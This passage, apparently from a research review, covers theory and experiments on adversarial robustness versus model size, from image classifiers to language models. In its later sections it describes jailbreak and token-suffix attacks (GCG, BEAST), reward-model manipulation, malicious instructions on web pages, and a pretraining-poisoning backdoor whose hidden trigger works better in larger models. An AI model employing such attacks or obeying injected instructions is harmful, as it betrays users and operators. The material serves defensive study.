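Two-layer networks with ordinary non-linearities don't have this loophole. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for every continuous activation made of straight pieces, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network bends only along certain flat boundaries, one or more per hidden unit, and bends along different boundaries can't cancel each other. If the Lipschitz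 constant is L, no bend can change the slope by more than 2L. Shmalo could therefore describe every smooth network of this kind with parameters of limited size, however large its original weights, and place a grid over those parameters. The conjecture remains open in general for other activations.

For a network with D layers, the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)). Bubeck and Sellke warn against concluding from this that adding layers is better than widening them, because the factor D nearly disappears if the product of the layers' stretching factors stays moderate. Szegedy and colleagues computed this product for AlexNet. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) covers networks with limited weights, where the unavoidable loss of smoothness shrinks exponentially with depth, so extra size can take the form of either width or depth.

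### A function with about nd parameters

Bubeck and Sellke also describe a smooth function that fits any labels with about nd parameters, so the law can't be much improved. Place a bump at each training input xᵢ, with a height equal to its label:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(\|x-x_i\|\big)\,y_i.$$

The function g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.41 apart, so each bump falls to zero before the next training input, and f equals yᵢ at every xᵢ. Since no bump is steep, the Lipschitz constant stays bounded as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. Storing the function takes d coordinates and one label per example, or n(d + 1) numbers. For n = 60,000 and d = 50, that is 3.06 million.

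With fewer parameters, the bumps must be steeper. If only p = 750,000 parameters are available, or 12.5 per example, the construction first projects the inputs onto about 12.5 dimensions, which halves the distances between them. The bumps must then be half as wide, so the Lipschitz constant doubles, as does √(nd/p). The same method achieves this scaling for parameter counts from nd down to nearly n.

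### Predictions for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST size curve from Mądry's group, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Robust accuracy on that curve jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10⁶. They assumed an effective dimension d between 15 and 150, which, multiplied by the n = 60,000 digits, gives a predicted size nd between 10⁶ and 10⁷ parameters. The upper end of the observed range overlaps the lower end of the predicted range, while the classical rule of one parameter per example predicts only a few times 10⁴.

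They list several reasons for caution:

- Nobody knows the right dimension. MNIST has 784 pixels, but published estimates of its effective dimension are only slightly above 10. A cluster of data that is physically small also behaves as if it had more dimensions.
- MNIST has no measured noise level. They treat the couple of per cent of digits that good ordinary models get wrong as the noise.
- The law concerns the training error and the Lipschitz constant, but Mądry's group measured robust accuracy on test images.
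- The law uses the ℓ2 norm, while the experiments used an ℓ∞ budget.

The difference in norms is a serious problem. The MNIST network from Mądry's group resists ℓ∞ attacks well, but Schott and colleagues found it only slightly harder to fool with ℓ2 changes than an ordinary network. The large networks on the size curve may therefore not be smooth in the law's sense, and their size could match nd for reasons unrelated to the law.

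ImageNet has 14 million images with about 200,000 values each, and Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the effective dimension of the images is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than that. By this estimate, a robust network needs at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small. Three years later, robust networks for smaller images were no larger. The record CIFAR-10 network, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, has 366 million parameters.

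This prediction depends heavily on its inputs. The same paper cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, and the usual ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images, not 14 million. The table gives nd for each combination, using 2,000 to represent a dimension two orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values.

| Training images | Effective dimension 2,000 | Effective dimension 40 |
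|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁸ |
| 1.28 million | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 5.1 × 10⁷ |

Depending on the choice, networks with 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters are either far too small or already large enough. The law may well describe how the required size grows, but we can't yet use it to determine how large an ImageNet network should be.

### Other kinds of data

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the inputs. They require only that every input lies within distance 1 of the origin, in any norm, and they prove two lower bounds:

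$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \eta\; n^{1/d}.$$

The first bound lacks the factor of d, so it rules out a smooth fit only when a model has fewer parameters than examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may be enough for general data, and point out that a network with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But a weaker lower bound doesn't show that fewer parameters are enough, and the stronger law still holds for data that satisfy isoperimetry.

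The second bound doesn't contain p, so extra parameters can't help. In a space of limited size, more points must lie closer together, and when two nearby points have different labels, any function that fits both must be steep between them. No function that fits the data, whatever its size, can stay smooth once n grows faster than exponentially in d.

Image datasets are probably not in this regime. For 60,000 digits, n^(1/d) is about 3 if d is 10 and barely above 1 if d is 784. The full theorem also divides this number by at least 768, so it has no practical consequence at these sizes.

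Wu and colleagues nevertheless recommend using fewer training examples when a dataset is very large for its dimension, or padding the inputs with extra coordinates to spread them out. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, training on hundreds of millions of generated images made networks much more robust. This result does not contradict the bounds, which apply only to models that fit the noise. A model with too much data to memorize may fit the underlying pattern instead. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had little more than one parameter per distinct training image.

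Some distributions satisfy a condition weaker than isoperimetry: large deviations are rare, but not as rare as for a normal distribution. Bubeck and Sellke noted that their argument gives only the weaker bound n√d/p for many of these distributions. With n = 60,000 and d = 50, a smooth fit would then need about 424,000 parameters instead of 3 million. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, recovers the original √(nd/p) for such data as long as p, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. The bound weakens for much larger models, and Peter constructs an example in which the original bound fails. The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit therefore depends on the shape of the data as well as on their number and dimension.

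### Why size is not enough

The bump function is as large as the law requires and fits every training label smoothly, but it returns zero for almost every new input, so it does not generalize. Robust accuracy on test images requires both smoothness and generalization, and Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two an open problem.

Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, the type that Hassani and Javanmard studied. By the measure of sensitivity that Bombari and colleagues use, these models remain non-robust however many parameters they have. In the same work, another simplified kind of network became robust once it had about nd parameters. Even a large enough model still needs a suitable design and training method.

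A small model can also escape the law:

- **The labels may have no noise.** Nakkiran's black and white squares need only a linear classifier, which is smooth and has one weight per pixel value. The theorem excludes such cases by assumption.
- **The model may not fit the noise.** Training can stop once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke see the success of early stopping in the experiments of Rice and colleagues as support for this idea.
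- **The steep parts may lie far from real images.** Shalizi's objection to the bounds for AlexNet applies here too, since a function can be steep somewhere and still change slowly around every photograph.

A smaller gap is that the original theorem measures training fit by squared error, whereas most classifiers use cross-entropy. Bubeck and Sellke give a version for other losses, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension by Das and colleagues to a broad family of losses that includes common classification losses.

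### Small robust networks cut from large ones

Even if a small network can represent a robust classifier, training may not find it. Pruning lets researchers study representation and training separately. They train a large network, set most of its weights to zero and train the remaining weights a little longer. If the result is robust, a small robust network exists. They can then train a network the size of the pruned one from scratch and see whether it is as robust.

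Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, made this comparison on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a 16-layer network. They first trained the whole network adversarially, then gave every weight an importance score. They adjusted the scores to minimize the adversarial loss while the network used only its highest-scoring weights. Finally, they removed the other weights and retrained those that remained. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts at 8/255. The full network scored 82.7% on clean images and 51.9% under attack.

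| Weights removed | Pruned from the large network | Same size, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

Removing nine-tenths of the weights reduced robust accuracy by only 2.4 points, so most of them weren't needed to represent a robust classifier. But they did help training find one, since with 1% of the weights, the pruned network was 17 points more robust than the one trained from scratch.

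The final network's size still matters. At 99% pruning, the network lost about a fifth of its robust accuracy and about an eighth of its clean accuracy. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same pattern in other work, where robustness falls before accuracy as compression increases. Part of the loss comes from the pruning method, though. The traditional method of removing the smallest weights left only 34.1% robust accuracy at 99% pruning. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024) introduced a method that was in most cases twice as accurate as HYDRA when only one weight in a thousand remained.

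Good initial weights don't replace training the large network. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) reports that small networks trained from scratch could not be both robust and accurate, even when they inherited their initial weights from the large one. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 26 pruning methods for robust networks, describes the general view that most parameters help training find a good solution and become unnecessary afterwards.

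None of this gets around the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke proved it for all models of a given size at once, so it makes no difference how someone found the parameters. They apply this to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. If the small network has s non-zero weights, chosen from p possible positions, the bound becomes roughly

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{s\,\log p}}.$$

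The limit on how smooth a distilled network can be depends on the original network's size only through its logarithm, so distilling from a network of any realistic size hardly raises that limit. A small network can be robust, but if it also fits the noise in its training labels, it can't be much smoother than the law allows for a network of its size.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, used the logarithmic term to explain why pruning after training works better than pruning before it. The choice of which weights to keep is itself a set of yes-or-no parameters, and if the choice depends on the data, it stores information about them. Kumar and colleagues replace p in the law with an effective parameter count:

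$$p_{\text{eff}}\ \approx\ \text{weights kept}\ +\ \text{information the choice of weights carries about the data}.$$

Suppose a network has a million weights and keeps 10,000. If the 10,000 are chosen without looking at the data, the effective count is about 10,000. If the choice depends on the data, it could carry up to about 81,000 bits of information about the data, which would raise the effective count to roughly 91,000. This would explain why small networks with good weights exist inside large ones but are hard to find without training the large ones first. Kumar and colleagues argue that pruning after training produces more informative choices than pruning before it, and their experiments support this, but they did not prove that real pruning methods come near the 81,000-bit limit.

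### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) claimed to make a network as robust as the best adversarially trained ones with little computation. If that were right, much of the computation that now goes into large robust networks would be unnecessary. They took a 152-layer network with ordinary ImageNet training and briefly retrained it on CIFAR images without adversarial examples. They reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best adversarially trained networks.

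The network receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32×32 down to 4×4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Separate classifiers read the network's intermediate layers, because an attack on the final layer usually has little effect on the earlier ones. A rule called CrossMax combines their predictions. It rescales the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the average. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered an image to fit a chosen class, the changes looked like that class to a person, as often happens with robust networks.

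An independent test found much lower robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and first reproduced high scores under AutoAttack. They then designed attacks for this particular defence and tested each on 100 images:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
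| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Best combination of attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

CrossMax and the random changes masked the defence's gradients by making the loss so jagged that gradient-based attacks got stuck. Attacking a version that used a simple average gave useful gradients, and the resulting images also fooled the real defence. The attack needed no new techniques. The changes the attack made to images were sometimes recognizable to people, so interpretable changes are not reliable evidence of robustness.

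The first version of this test reported robustness near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack.

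Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence, which uses all 54 layers of the network, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That is higher than the public version's 13.6%, but less than half the accuracy originally claimed. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger and adversarially trained versions because the developers had not released them. The method seems to provide some robustness without adversarial training, but far less than the best adversarially trained networks have.

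## Are larger language models harder to attack?

Larger language models resist attacks better on some tasks. Without adversarial training, this benefit is inconsistent, and some larger models do worse than smaller ones. Adversarial training makes the effect of size more consistent. Larger models also need fewer training examples than smaller ones to learn to resist an attack, although each example takes more computation. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

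### Text has no natural budget

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can change a pixel's value by as little as 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, but can only replace, add or remove a token. Replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a string of gibberish after the sentence may leave its meaning intact. No norm therefore separates the changes that preserve meaning from those that don't, and many attackers don't try to hide their changes to text. Researchers usually limit the number of added tokens or the attacker's computation instead. Even a limit of ten added tokens leaves about 10⁴⁷ possible additions if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

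This also complicates adversarial training. The min-max objective of Mądry's group needs a set of allowed changes that leave the correct answer the same. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that nobody can specify this set in advance for language models. People can judge whether one reworded request still breaks a safety policy, but they can't search through every possible rewording. Developers train their models against known attacks, and attackers then find new ones.

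A successful attack is also harder to define for a chatbot, which can give endlessly many undesirable answers, than for a classifier, whose answer is either right or wrong. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) therefore prefer to study models that score text, where an attack succeeds if the worse text gets the higher score. Studies of chatbots usually count jailbreaks, in which a model answers a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, and often rely on a second model to judge the answers.

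### Size without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, is the broadest test of how size affects robustness. It covers ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and five models from Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same way, so they differ mainly in size.

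The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and training it on 20,000 examples per task. They used six tasks for Pythia: spotting spam, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, judging whether chatbot responses were helpful, judging whether they were harmless, checking whether two passwords matched, and comparing the lengths of two words. They used the first four for Qwen2.5. Each attack added 10 or 25 tokens to the text. GCG chose the tokens using gradients, BEAST used a black-box search, and a baseline attack added tokens at random. The attack success rate counts only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's lower accuracy on unattacked text doesn't inflate its rate.

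Under GCG, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than the 124-million-parameter one. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and there was no clear trend on helpfulness. Part of the variation may come from the tasks themselves. On helpfulness, the smallest and largest Pythia models both had a clean accuracy of about 61%, little better than guessing, and answers that uncertain are probably easy to change at any model size.

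Howe and colleagues also tested the chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests and found that the larger models were consistently more robust. They attribute this to the chatbots' safety training, since larger models learn more from each training example. This comparison is less even than the others because the researchers attacked only the requests that a model had refused, and before any attack the smallest chatbot refused only 56% of the harmful requests, while the largest refused 98%.

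Tamber and colleagues tested three reward models of different sizes, and the middle-sized one did best. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. All three models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and, as far as the researchers know, had no adversarial training. The researchers edited responses that people had rejected, taking up to 512 steps, and counted an attack as successful if the edited response outscored the preferred one. In the last column, an attack succeeded if inserting an unrelated sentence into a preferred response raised its score. The figures in brackets are the average number of steps, counting each failure as 512.

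| Parameters | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps guided by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did no better overall than the 1-billion-parameter model and was the most vulnerable to inserted sentences, so the results rule out a dependable benefit from size in this series. The 3-billion-parameter model did best, by a margin too large to be sampling noise. But there is only one model per size, and the largest was built on an earlier release of Meta's Llama than the other two, so the results don't show that three billion parameters is a good size in general.

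Jailbreak tests from 2026 gave similar results. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models (rank correlation −0.64), but with only seven models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 18.4% on one with 8 billion, but 62.0% on a Mistral model with 7 billion, so the developer and the training mattered more than size. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models were of intermediate size in the Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma (12 billion) series.

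None of these models is close to the frontier. Developers of the strongest models seldom publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't plot their robustness against size. Earlier studies disagree. Howe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues in which larger models were generally harder for human testers to break, though it compared only three sizes. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues in which models with more pretraining computation were less robust on jailbreak benchmarks.

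Poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data, worked better on larger models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A hidden trigger worked at least once in 32 tries for 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

### What adversarial training changes

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers against GCG. In each round, they attacked the current model on 200 more examples and added the results to a pool, much as Szegedy and colleagues had done with digits. They trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or rose, whereas it had fallen for the CIFAR-10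 network from Mądry's group.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round takes more in a large model. Large models that were more robust before the training stayed ahead by a similar proportion afterward.

Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, and this resistance carried over equally well at every size. Size mattered more when the attacker put the added tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. Large models then kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack. Training against random tokens helped small models more than large ones, reducing GCG's success rate against the small models from over 95% to under 75%.

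Search models show the contrast between ordinary and adversarial training most clearly. A dense retriever turns a query and a passage into vectors and ranks passages by how well the vectors match. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained retrievers with 0.5 to 87 million parameters and attacked them by swapping words in irrelevant passages for synonyms. After ordinary training, larger retrievers tended to be more robust, but the results were too erratic for any formula to fit. After adversarial training, the loss under attack fell smoothly with the number of parameters N:

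$$L(N)=\left(\frac{6.94\times10^{5}}{N}\right)^{1.14}+0.22.$$

This curve explains about 91% of the variation (R² = 0.908). It gives a loss of 0.88 at a million parameters, 0.27 at ten million and 0.22 at 87 million. The loss therefore almost stops falling within the range tested, although these models are tiny. The level at which it stops is uncertain, because the study's separate formula for the amount of training data implies a much lower loss for the largest model. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on attacked examples makes a model's behaviour under attack more consistent. But they tested only one type of attack, and Howe's results with tokens at the start of the text suggest that this consistency may not extend to unfamiliar attacks.

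Training against several attacks at once helps against some attacks more than others. When Tamber and colleagues applied four kinds of adversarial training together to a reward model with 3 billion parameters, the success rate of simple edits fell from 93.3% to 62.7%, and that of gradient-guided swaps fell from 95.3% to 64.7%. Swaps guided by a language model needed more steps but still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%. Chatbots trained with these more robust reward models gave better responses, according to another AI model that compared them.

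### Attack compute against defence compute

Attackers can also spend more. Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose smoothly with computation for every model size, with or without adversarial training. They plotted p, the success rate, on a log-odds scale against the logarithm of the attacker's computation C. On such a plot, a straight line with slope a means

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,\log_{10}C+b.$$

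Using ten times as much computation multiplies the attacker's odds of success by 10ᵃ, where a is the slope. This would raise a 10% success rate to 26% if the slope were 0.5, and to about 17% if it were 0.25. Larger models usually had smaller slopes, but not in every combination of model family, task and attack.

Attacking a larger model takes more computation even if it is no more robust, because each attack step runs the model. To account for this, the researchers divided the attacker's computation by the computation used to pretrain the model. Both grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so for models trained on the same amount of text, the ratio mostly reflects the number of attack steps. Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more steps to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed similar numbers of steps across sizes.

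Attacks take very little computation compared with pretraining. On the spam task, a millionth of the pretraining computation was enough for a 50% success rate. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the largest Pythia model, or roughly a minute on one leading AI chip. Adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation cut the same attack's success rate to under 10%.

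To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues held the success rate on spam at 2% and asked how much more the attacker had to spend as the defender spent more on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope s of the resulting line gives

$$C_{\text{attack}}\ \propto\ C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}.$$

The slope was below 1 at every size. If it were 0.5, for example, and a defender quadrupled their computation, the attacker would only have to double theirs to succeed as often. So when both sides double their computation, attacks succeed more often. Against a new type of attack, the slope was even lower.

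For the same fraction of pretraining computation spent on defence, however, attackers needed a larger fraction to succeed against larger models. If this continues as models grow, a successful attack will eventually require more computation than the defence against it. This prediction extrapolates from models of up to 6.7 billion parameters facing the attack they had trained against. It also compares the computation needed to attack one text with the computation used for defensive training, which is done once for all texts. The balance therefore depends on whether an attacker needs a single jailbreak or wants thousands of spam emails to get through.

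A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever that they had adversarially trained against simple edits. A search of up to 128 steps succeeded 9.3% of the time, while a wider search of up to 512 steps succeeded 78.0% of the time. Without adversarial training, the rates were 72.2% and 99.7%. A comparison of model sizes therefore needs an attack strong enough to be effective against every model compared.

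### A theorem about learning from examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. *Bigger Is Safer* proves a bound on how well this works when an adversary chooses the tasks. The bound applies to a much simplified transformer, with one layer and linear attention, that predicts numbers. Each task has a hidden vector β with d entries, and the prompt contains N examples of the form y = x·β plus noise. With optimal training, this model does the same as ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the estimate of β small.

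The adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein distance). The expected error under the worst such shift is at most

$$\text{ordinary error}+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^{2}}{\sqrt{N}}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The second term is the penalty for moving the average task, and the third is the penalty for making the tasks more varied. The relevant measure of capacity is m, the dimension of each attention head (a unit that compares tokens with one another), not the number of parameters. Raising m from 64 to 256 halves the second term, so while that term dominates, the model can tolerate a shift twice as large. This gives the paper's main rule, that the largest safe shift grows as √m. The third term doesn't contain m, so only more examples help against large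 shifts. The √(d/m) factor depends on assumptions about how attention heads scale.

In simulations with m from 4 to 1,024, the safe shift grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. The simulations broke some of the theorem's assumptions by design, for instance by using noise with more extreme values, so the rule doesn't require ideal conditions. But they used only simple regression tasks.

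The evidence from real models is much less clear-cut. The researchers gave labelled examples to 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, flipped some of the labels, and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which each model still had 70% accuracy. With eight examples, this share rose with size among the Qwen2.5 chatbots, from 44% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51% at 1.5 billion and 59% at 3 billion. With four examples, however, the 3-billion model reached 60% and the 7-billion model only 57%. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model's greater depth, since both have the same head dimension.

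A model that stays accurate when most of its examples are wrong can't be learning from them in the way the theorem describes, and must rely partly on what it learned before seeing them. The test's stated range also covers only 0 to 50% wrong examples. Because of the 70% threshold, models that failed the task even with correct labels scored near zero regardless of size. The paper calls these results qualitative. Flipped labels are also a different threat from a jailbreak.

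### More reasoning instead of more parameters

A model can also use more computation while it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they reply, and developers can let them reason for longer without changing the models' parameters. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes models harder to attack, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from 2024. They did no adversarial training against the attacks they used and gave the models no information about them.

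The clearest results came from tasks with unambiguous answers. In one set of tasks, the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. The rate sometimes rose first, because a model with very little reasoning couldn't work out the answer the attacker wanted. When web pages contained malicious instructions, longer reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings. White-box attacks also became less effective, but strong ones still succeeded often at the longest reasoning times tested.

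When attackers requested harmful information, longer reasoning made the models much more robust to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, but it did little when another model could keep rewording a request until one version worked. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this failure to ambiguity, because an attacker can often rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly breaks the rules, yet the automatic grader still counts the answer as a successful attack. This explanation is plausible for information with legitimate uses. However, the tasks in which the attack success rate fell towards zero had much clearer rules than most safety policies.

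Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts collected at the other levels.

| | Least reasoning | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
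| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the work needed for a new attack and halved the success rate of existing ones. Even at that level, a person needed only about 23 attempts to succeed. With only 80 prompts, the differences among the top three levels in the second row are not meaningful.

The o1 experiments with images are weaker evidence. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on photographs altered to fool Google's Bard, but nobody had adapted the alterations to o1, and accuracy on the unaltered photographs rose too.

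The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* finds that it adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. Less robust models benefit when the attacker has a smaller budget, which keeps the attacked inputs closer to the models' training data.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, obtained similar gains with smaller open models, including some from the Qwen3 family. But they also found that when attackers can access the intermediate reasoning, models become less robust the longer they reason. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial remedy, because attackers may be able to extract it, and models that use outside tools while they reason remain vulnerable.
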